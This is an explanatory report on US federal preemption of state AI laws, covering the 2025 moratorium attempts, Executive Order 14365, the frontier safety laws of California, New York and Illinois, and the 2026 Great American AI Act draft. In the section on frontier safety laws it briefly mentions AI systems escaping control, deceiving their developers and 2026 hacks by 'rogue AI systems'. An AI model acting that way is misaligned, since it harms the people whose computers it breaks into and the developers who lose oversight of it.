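# The June 2026 letter from over 130 groups against the Great American AI Act

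## How federal law overrides state law, and what AI laws the states have passed

On 18 June 2026 the advocacy group Demand Progress and more than 130 unions, consumer groups and other organizations wrote to the leaders of both parties in the US Congress. They asked Congress to reject the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts). The draft would set federal rules for the largest AI developers and bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

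Demand Progress runs petitions and open letters on civil liberties and technology. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. A separate charity, the Demand Progress Education Fund, can take deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits. In its press release on the letter, Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), the group appeals for "grassroots contributions" and credits them with making its work possible. Neither organization has to publish its donors' names, so the appeal does not show where most of the money comes from. The group had also gathered signatures against earlier federal proposals. More than 140 organizations joined Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*, and more than 250 joined Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*.

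### Preemption, floors and ceilings

The letter's signers want Congress not to use its power to override state law, which is called preemption. This power comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution, which makes the Constitution and federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to them. When a state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the federal law overrides it.

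Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by specifying in a statute which ones it overrides. If the statute contains no such provision, a court may still find that preemption is implied. It can do so when state and federal law conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. It can also do so when federal regulation covers a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law.

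Recent AI bills have tried more than one of these routes, as Jung (2026) points out in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would preempt state laws that conflict with its own provisions. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, expects a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell to preempt state laws implicitly, by letting federal agencies occupy the field. That would be surprising, because the bill deals in voluntary best practices and field preemption normally rests on binding federal rules. The Obernolte–Trahan draft preempts state laws expressly, which is why much of the later argument is about what the word "development" means.

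A president cannot do any of this alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is a little too sweeping for agencies, because an agency's rules can preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency the power to make them.

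Preemption also comes in degrees. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. For example, employers must pay at least the federal minimum wage, and many states require more. A federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. Federal law prescribes the health warnings on cigarette packets, for instance, and states cannot require sterner ones. Congress can even set a ceiling by forbidding state rules while writing few of its own. The June letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), asks for a floor and objects to the draft as a ceiling.

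### From discussion draft to law

When the groups wrote their letter, the Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, which is bill text published for comment. Obernolte and Trahan had released the draft but had not introduced it in Congress, so it had no bill number or assigned committee, and they could still rewrite it freely. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary from the day after the release, notes that the two sponsors wanted feedback before formal introduction, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the same purpose. Demand Progress's press release incorrectly calls the Act "introduced".

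The first formal step is for a member to introduce the bill by filing its text. The bill receives a number, and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. The main House committee for this subject is Energy and Commerce, where both sponsors have seats. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full House, or it may do nothing, which is how most bills end. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate before a majority can pass it. Both chambers must approve identical text, and the president then signs or vetoes it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

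Sponsors of a controversial measure can avoid a separate vote on it by attaching it to a large bill that Congress feels bound to pass, such as the annual defense bill. Bills that have not become law die at the end of each two-year Congress. The Congress that received the letter ends on 3 January 2027.

### The frontier safety laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the state laws most similar to the draft, because they regulate the same few companies in much the same way. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that specializes in data privacy, finds that the draft's safety rules closely resemble theirs.

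All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they then do about it, and how they protect its weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy) from theft. Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and must report serious incidents to the state.

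These laws address catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. California and New York use the same definition, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which is also the source for most of the comparison below. The dates of enactment come from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on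 Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
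| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

As of early December 2026, only California's law is in effect. New York's takes effect in less than a month. California is still deciding how to implement its law, and *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), argues that the state's choices will have effects well beyond its borders.

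Illinois became the first state to require an audit when it enacted SB 315, Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The auditor sees unredacted documents and cannot have a financial stake in the developer or take a fee that depends on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer can also satisfy the Illinois law by following a federal standard instead, if a state agency has designated that standard, including its requirements for audits and incident reports, as equivalent. SB 315 also preempts any regulation of frontier models by Illinois cities.

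These laws mainly require transparency. A large developer in Illinois pays a penalty if it breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, but the statute does not set a level of safety that a model must reach before release. Some who are wary of regulation like this limited approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

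The Illinois text also leaves gaps. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, mostly death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI system that breaks into someone else's computers and hurts nobody could easily fit none of the four. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems in 2026, one of which involved OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's paper that the narrower coverage was a mistake.

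### California's laws on training data and on marking AI content

Two other California laws come up repeatedly in the dispute over the draft. Both apply to far more companies than SB 53 does and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it, covering twelve listed topics, according to the court's account of the law in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in late 2025, citing the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. The law could therefore be struck down even if federal law does not preempt it. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as PPC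 Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records a July brief in support of transparency. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also signed the June letter, expected a ruling before the end of the year. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

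SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, covers the output of generative AI systems. It was due to start on 1 January 2026, but an amending bill, summarized in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), delayed it to August. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the duties began on 2 August and apply to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They cover images, video and audio but not text. A provider must embed a hidden mark in this content that records the system's name and version and the date. It must also let users add a visible label and offer a free public tool that checks whether a file came from its system. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

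The law will cover large online platforms from 1 January 2027, when they must start detecting the hidden marks and showing users what they find. It will cover makers of cameras and recorders from 2028. A follow-up bill, SB 1000, may change the details. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) promotes the bill, and the version that Morgan Lewis reviewed in August would remove the million-user threshold.

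### Other state AI laws

Most state AI laws are about particular uses of AI, and the range is wide.

- **Hiring and firing.** Illinois has since 2024 had a law on its books that exposes employers to civil rights claims if their AI hiring tools discriminate, as Bloomberg Law's *Pritzker Signs AI Hiring Bias, Digital Replica Bills Into Law* (2024) reported. California's SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone on the word of an automated system alone, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).
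- **Chatbots and children.** California's SB 1119 makes companies that run companion chatbots assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe.
- **Health care.** Illinois passed a law on AI in psychotherapy in 2025.
- **Advertising.** New York requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers.
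- **Digital replicas.** Tennessee, California and Arkansas protect people against unauthorized AI copies of themselves, in laws that the June letter lists.
- **Self-driving cars.** Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky require that an autonomous car can obey traffic law and stop safely if its system fails, to take another of the letter's examples.
- **Layoffs.** Connecticut makes employers who give notice of a mass layoff tell the state whether it is related to AI.

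Colorado passed something broader, a general law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court blocked enforcement that month. The legislature then moved to replace the law with a narrower one, as Jung recounts. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found the same retreat in other states in June. Governors had vetoed sweeping bills they thought were too hard on industry, and legislators came back with targeted ones.

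The number of state AI laws depends heavily on what one counts. There are three frontier safety laws. Tobey and colleagues link to a tally of 12 state laws on companion chatbots. WilmerHale counts three states with laws on independent AI auditors (California, Connecticut and Virginia), but according to Future of Privacy Forum, the Virginia law only orders a study of the idea. A total that includes studies, deepfake statutes and rules for driverless cars will be many times higher than one limited to duties on AI developers. Both camps use this ambiguity without giving an actual count. President Trump has warned of "50 State Regulatory Regimes", while the June letter refers to an "exceedingly small number" of regulatory bills.

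State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told AP, and Republicans were among the sponsors. At the start of December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator announced a bill to slow AI development itself with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) called "speed limits".

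## Attempts to block state AI laws from May 2025 to March 2026, and the letters against them

Republicans in Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to preempt most state AI laws, each time through a larger bill. President Trump then issued an executive order against the state laws and asked Congress to pass a statute. Demand Progress had organized a letter against each congressional attempt, so its June 2026 letter was its third such letter in thirteen months.

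### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. They planned to pass the package through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The moratorium could therefore pass without Democratic support if almost every Republican backed it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 29 to 24 along party lines on 14 May, according to National Law Review.

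The provision was about 450 words long, according to Tuquero (2025) in PolitiFact. The version the House passed would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted by DLA Piper). It covered both existing and future laws.

The moratorium exempted federal law, laws of general applicability and measures that promote innovation, according to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed it. Before the floor vote, House Republicans also exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported.

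Courts would have had trouble separating laws that "facilitate" AI, which states could go on enforcing, from laws that "regulate" it, which they could not, because many laws do both. A licensing scheme for driverless cars, for example, allows them on the road but also restricts them. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argues that a ban on all state AI laws would at least have been simpler to administer. Alvarez adds that the moratorium's definitions could cover virtually any computational tool, and that private companies as well as the federal government could have sued to enforce it.

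### The letter of 19 May 2025

Demand Progress sent its first letter three days before the House vote. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) had more than 140 signatures and went to Speaker Mike Johnson, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and the other members of Congress. Many signatures came from unions, including the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, National Nurses United, the American Federation of Musicians and the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes at Google's parent company. Public Citizen, the National Consumer Law Center, the Southern Poverty Law Center and EPIC also signed, as did Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI safety campaign groups Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

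The signers' main concern was accountability. They wrote that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and that states were dealing with harms people had already suffered, such as chatbots that held sexual conversations with minors, biased AI decisions about medical care, and sexual deepfakes of women and girls. If those state laws were suspended and nothing replaced them, they argued, even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". They also argued that regulation ultimately helps the industry because people adopt new technology when they have reason to trust it, and pointed to attorneys general in Alabama and Texas, as well as California and New Jersey, who wanted to bring AI cases.

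The letter exaggerates when it calls the moratorium a "total immunity provision". People could still have sued under ordinary tort law, and states could still have enforced their civil rights and fraud statutes. The signers wrote that regulators often cannot apply such statutes unless another law lets them see how an AI system works. That is a fair point, but difficulty enforcing a law falls well short of immunity. Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress also exaggerated when she said in the group's press release that state laws against nonconsensual deepfakes "will all be wiped away". The exemption for criminal penalties would have saved many of them, at least in the House version.

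### The Senate's version and the vote of 1 July 2025

The House passed the whole package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Some members had not noticed the moratorium. "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," wrote Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, on 3 June.

The Senate could not adopt the House text unchanged because its Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of reconciliation bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore released a text on 5 June that tied the moratorium to funding. It offered $500 million for AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections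 in poorly served areas.

This satisfied the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, but alarmed states that were counting on money from BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband program. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said all of that money was at stake. Her staff's memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, explains how the federal agency running the program could withdraw money it had already committed to a state, and how the AI condition would attach once the agency committed that money again. Cruz replied that the pause was "voluntary" because only states choosing to take a share of the new $500 million had to pause anything, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. His committee also said in *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* that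 participating states would keep their "tech-neutral" laws on matters such as consumer protection.

Unlike the House text, the Senate text did not exempt criminal laws. Alvarez gives the example of a Utah statute that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Utah might have been unable to enforce it under the Senate text.

Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, by lawyers at Covington & Burling, counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against the proposal. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators from every state had written to Congress in early June. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over the death of her 14-year-old son, wrote that a moratorium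 would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican opponent. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice, and Nashville's country music industry wanted to keep it. In the last days of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on online child safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) cites critics who said that even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), advocacy groups argued that this was a loophole that could strip Tennessee of the protections Blackburn was trying to save. She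 abandoned the deal less than a day after making it.

Blackburn, Cantwell, Susan Collins and Ed Markey then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He was also one of three Republicans who voted against the budget bill.

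Cruz and everyone else who had wanted the moratorium voted for the amendment. They had almost certainly lost by then. Andrews' *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had spoken out against the provision from the start. Together with the 47 senators on the Democratic side, they had enough votes to strip it, with 51. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Cruz offered to let the amendment pass by voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. At that point, a vote to keep the provision could not save it and would have put a senator on record against state laws that protect children.

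The 99 votes do not mean that 99 senators opposed preemption. Cruz said on the floor that the compromise "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Cruz was describing a close fight he had lost, but Alvarez, who wanted the moratorium defeated, agrees with the underlying point. She attributes the result to how Cruz had to draft the text to fit the reconciliation rules. Demand Progress later said that Congress had "overwhelmingly rejected this kind of ban", which accurately describes the vote but misrepresents the senators' views on preemption.

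### The case for stopping the states

The moratorium's supporters argued that companies cannot reasonably comply with dozens of different state laws, and that the United States would fall behind China if they had to try. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company would comply with 50 sets of rules. Cruz predicted that differing state laws would drive AI development abroad. Obernolte, who co-wrote the Great American AI Act a year later, warned that letting many states set their own rules was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI", as Tuquero reported.

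Many supporters of preemption were most worried about small companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects statements from groups including the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, wrote there that the patchwork of state laws had become "a complete barrier to entry" for firms with small budgets. R Street Institute's later *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* argues more cautiously that large firms may be able to absorb the costs but new entrants cannot, so conflicting state laws protect incumbents. Its signers wanted temporary preemption to give Congress time to write a national framework. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute likewise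 defended the moratorium as a pause for "getting regulation right over getting it fast".

The argument is reasonable, but supporters offered little evidence of how large the compliance costs are. None of the statements in the committee's collection gives a figure. The most prominent number came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Its analysis, which S&P Global (2025) reported in December, found that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The association expected the savings to come from cheaper government purchasing and extra tax revenue from an AI-driven productivity boom. The figure is therefore an interested party's forecast about economic growth and federal budgets, and does not measure what companies spend on complying with state laws.

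Supporters also often cited the roughly 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures, though most bills fail. By June 2025, states had adopted at least 75 new AI measures that year, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures that Tuquero cites. She found that most of the enacted laws dealt with particular subjects, such as health care, elections, employment, crime and the government's own use of AI. Most of these laws would have little effect on a startup selling accounting software.

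Alvarez concedes that small firms' worries "may not be baseless" but thinks large companies stood to gain at least as much, because they would escape state scrutiny. She also accuses the industry of helping to cause the patchwork by opposing federal privacy bills that would have set a single national standard. Opponents stressed that the moratorium contained no such standard. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said it would have stopped states from protecting residents while "offering nothing in return at the federal level". The later proposals from the White House and from Obernolte and Trahan both try to address this objection.

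### The defense bill of November and December 2025

Republican leaders kept trying to block state AI laws. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI laws, and in September Cruz released a legislative framework that again included a moratorium. On 17 November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that House leaders were considering adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Trump endorsed the plan on social media the next day, writing, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

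Blocking state AI laws through a defense bill was politically harder than the summer attempt, because a defense bill does not go through reconciliation and so needs 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the idea a "poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that nobody could argue it had anything to do with defense.

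On 19 November Demand Progress sent its second letter, this time signed by more than 250 organizations. The signers it names include Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Children's Advocacy Institute, Friends of the Earth and the Tech Oversight Project. Parts of the letter repeat the May text word for word, including a long sentence on rent-setting algorithms, cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the group's public case had shifted towards children. In the press release Peterson-Cassin accused AI companies of releasing chatbots that "contributed to multiple teen suicides". Demand Progress also cited polls in which large majorities of voters wanted government oversight of AI companies.

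The groups warned that a ban would leave Americans "totally unable to hold AI companies accountable". They could not have known that, because House leaders had not released any text. They were reusing language about an earlier provision that had failed, and assuming the new one would be equally broad. That assumption was probably right, since Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* later described the proposal as overriding most state AI laws without adding any federal rules.

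In early December House leaders left preemption out of the final defense bill. Scalise told reporters that the bill wasn't the "best place" for it and that Republicans would look for another route. Trump wanted the ban, but Republican attorneys general, state lawmakers and prominent figures in his own movement opposed it. Jeffries had said on 1 December that nobody had yet brought the proposal to the leadership level, which suggests Republicans had made little progress in winning over the Democrats they needed.

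### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Its full text, in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the supporters' familiar argument about 50 regulatory regimes and adds two complaints. One is that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and the other is that some state laws reach beyond the state's own borders. The order then gives a series of instructions to federal officials:

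- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
- States on that list lose their remaining BEAD money for anything other than building networks, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider making their discretionary grants conditional on a state having no such law, or on its promising not to enforce one.
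- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal law against deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make an AI model alter "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order partly confirmed the Democrats' fear about broadband money. Cruz had insisted in June that only new money was at stake, but the order targeted funds from the existing program.

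None of these steps cancels a state law, as the law firm Taft points out in its *Executive Order 14365*. Trump acknowledges in the order that he "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard. An executive order instructs the federal executive branch, which does not include the states. The task force can sue, for example by arguing that a state law interferes unconstitutionally with interstate commerce, but a judge decides the case. The two commissions need authority from Congress to preempt state laws, and Congress has never expressly put the Federal Communications Commission in charge of AI models. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge agreed that the country needs a unified standard but said that "only Congress can actually enact one".

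An order can still put pressure on states, because a legislature may hesitate to pass a law that could lose the state a federal grant or draw a legal challenge from the Justice Department. Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination is the only state law that the order singles out, and the department later joined xAI in challenging it.

The order also barred the White House's planned bill from preempting otherwise lawful state measures on child safety, on data centers and other AI infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The 2025 moratorium had no specific exemption for child safety until the short-lived compromise with Blackburn, and the lack of one had badly hurt Cruz's effort to pass it.

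### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, prepared the four-page document, which makes 27 recommendations in seven areas (Digital Health Insights, *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress*, 2026). The framework is not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to the law firm Proskauer, the administration wanted Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year.

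This time the White House proposed some federal protections along with preemption. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it recommended that Congress require privacy safeguards and age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, and give parents tools to manage them. Other recommendations cover free speech, copyright, data centers and worker training. Existing agencies would handle oversight, and the White House warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability.

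The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their say over where data centers go, and control of the AI they buy, AP reported in the Daily Herald. But they would lose the power to regulate AI development. Governor Newsom's office responded that Trump was again "trying to gut laws in California that keep our residents safe". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the framework "thin on details". The four-page framework did not settle which burdens are undue or where AI development ends, and the second question would matter most in the dispute over the Obernolte–Trahan draft.

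Blackburn, who had sunk the moratorium, had released her own discussion draft two days earlier. The 291-page draft, called the Trump America AI Act, proposed "one federal rulebook for AI". It follows the White House on most points but differs on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The proposal was largely consistent with her position in the 2025 debate, when she said that Congress should not block the states until it had passed preemptive laws of its own on children's safety and privacy online.

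## The Great American AI Act draft of 4 June 2026

When the White House and Blackburn published their plans in March 2026, Jay Obernolte was already working on his own. He had supported the 2025 moratorium, but by February he had decided that preemption should come with federal rules. Without them, he said in an interview quoted in *The Hill Republican who could get deal* (2026), "essentially you're saying that there's no regulation", and he didn't blame people for disliking that. Opponents of the moratorium had made the same objection a year earlier. After two failed attempts to block state laws without federal rules, senior lobbyists for AI companies also backed combining the two, but Obernolte still needed a Democrat to support the plan.

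### The search for a Democratic partner

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the obvious candidate because he and Obernolte had led the House's AI task force in the previous Congress, and Obernolte backed a wide-ranging AI bill that Lieu introduced in early 2026. That bill avoided preemption, according to *AI bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*, a news report posted by Lieu's office. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley and wanted a deal with Republicans, withdrew his support from Obernolte's proposal in May. Lieu and Liccardo both balked at preempting the states, according to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*, by Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) in Politico.

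Lori Trahan was a surprising partner because she had helped defeat the moratorium. She said she changed course because of Mythos, a model announced by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 that could find thousands of security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. "After Mythos, I went to work," she wrote in CommonWealth Beacon's *Congress must act now on AI*. She argued that no federal law governed how companies build and test such systems, and that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. People had told Congress to wait before regulating financial derivatives and social media, and she thought the public was still suffering the consequences.

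Trahan took a political risk. Obernolte had a poor record of reaching deals with Democrats, according to *The Democrat who thinks she can land an AI deal with Republicans* (2026), and Trahan was a possible candidate for vice chair of the House Democratic caucus. When asked about her AI talks, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said he hadn't discussed them with her.

The two negotiators disagreed most about whether the federal rules should be mandatory. Obernolte leaned towards a light or even voluntary system in which companies would choose what to disclose, while Trahan wanted mandatory reporting, according to Politico's *House talks look at blocking some state AI laws, including in California* (2026). They also argued over how long preemption should last, discussing two years in mid-May before settling on three. Trahan got her mandatory rules, so Obernolte seems to have conceded more on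 that issue and Trahan more on the length of preemption.

### The letter of 21 May 2026

Leading Democrats in the Massachusetts legislature wrote to Trahan within hours of learning about the talks, warning her not to block them from regulating AI. On 21 May, 47 organizations led by The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, sent her a second letter. The signers included Demand Progress, Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and many children's online safety groups.

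The signers urged Trahan to withdraw from the deal and to say publicly that she would not support any AI bill that preempts state law. They reminded her that she had been their ally against the moratorium. They also linked the deal to Leading the Future, a political fund that they said had backing from Trump's allies at OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz and was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterm elections. They offered to work with her on federal minimum standards instead.

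Like the groups that wrote to Congress in November 2025, the signers were objecting to a text they had not seen. They warned that preemption could threaten a Massachusetts statute against deepfake revenge porn. This turned out to be a poor example, because the draft released two weeks later leaves states free to regulate the use of AI, and the statute punishes people for what they do to others with such images.

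Trahan argued in her op-ed that a federal standard for model development could take the strongest provisions from state law and leave states free to protect residents from AI systems that "discriminate, deceive, or endanger".

### The release and the authors' case

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on 4 June with four other House members: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Their statements in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) vary in enthusiasm. Houchin said the draft "strikes the right balance" and warned that 50 different state laws would help China. Peters called it "an encouraging first step" and wanted to hear from the people affected. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for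 Law & AI, wrote in the commentary *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders.

The sponsors made their case the same day in a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They praised the "serious work" of California, New York and Illinois but argued that a model built in one state affects people in all 50. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote. They said a single national standard would extend the protections to everyone and spare companies from following dozens of legal regimes. They also argued that the policy would survive changes of government only if both parties wrote it.

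The first argument is a good reason for federal rules, but not for stopping states from adding to them, because a federal floor would also protect people in every state. Only the sponsors' second point, about the burden on companies, supports a ceiling. The sponsors wanted a framework "durable enough" to outlast changes in Congress, but they did not mention in the op-ed that the framework's main parts would expire after three years.

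Trump had signed an executive order that week inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review before release. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and its March framework had asked Congress not to create a new body to write AI rules. The draft gives that power to an existing office.

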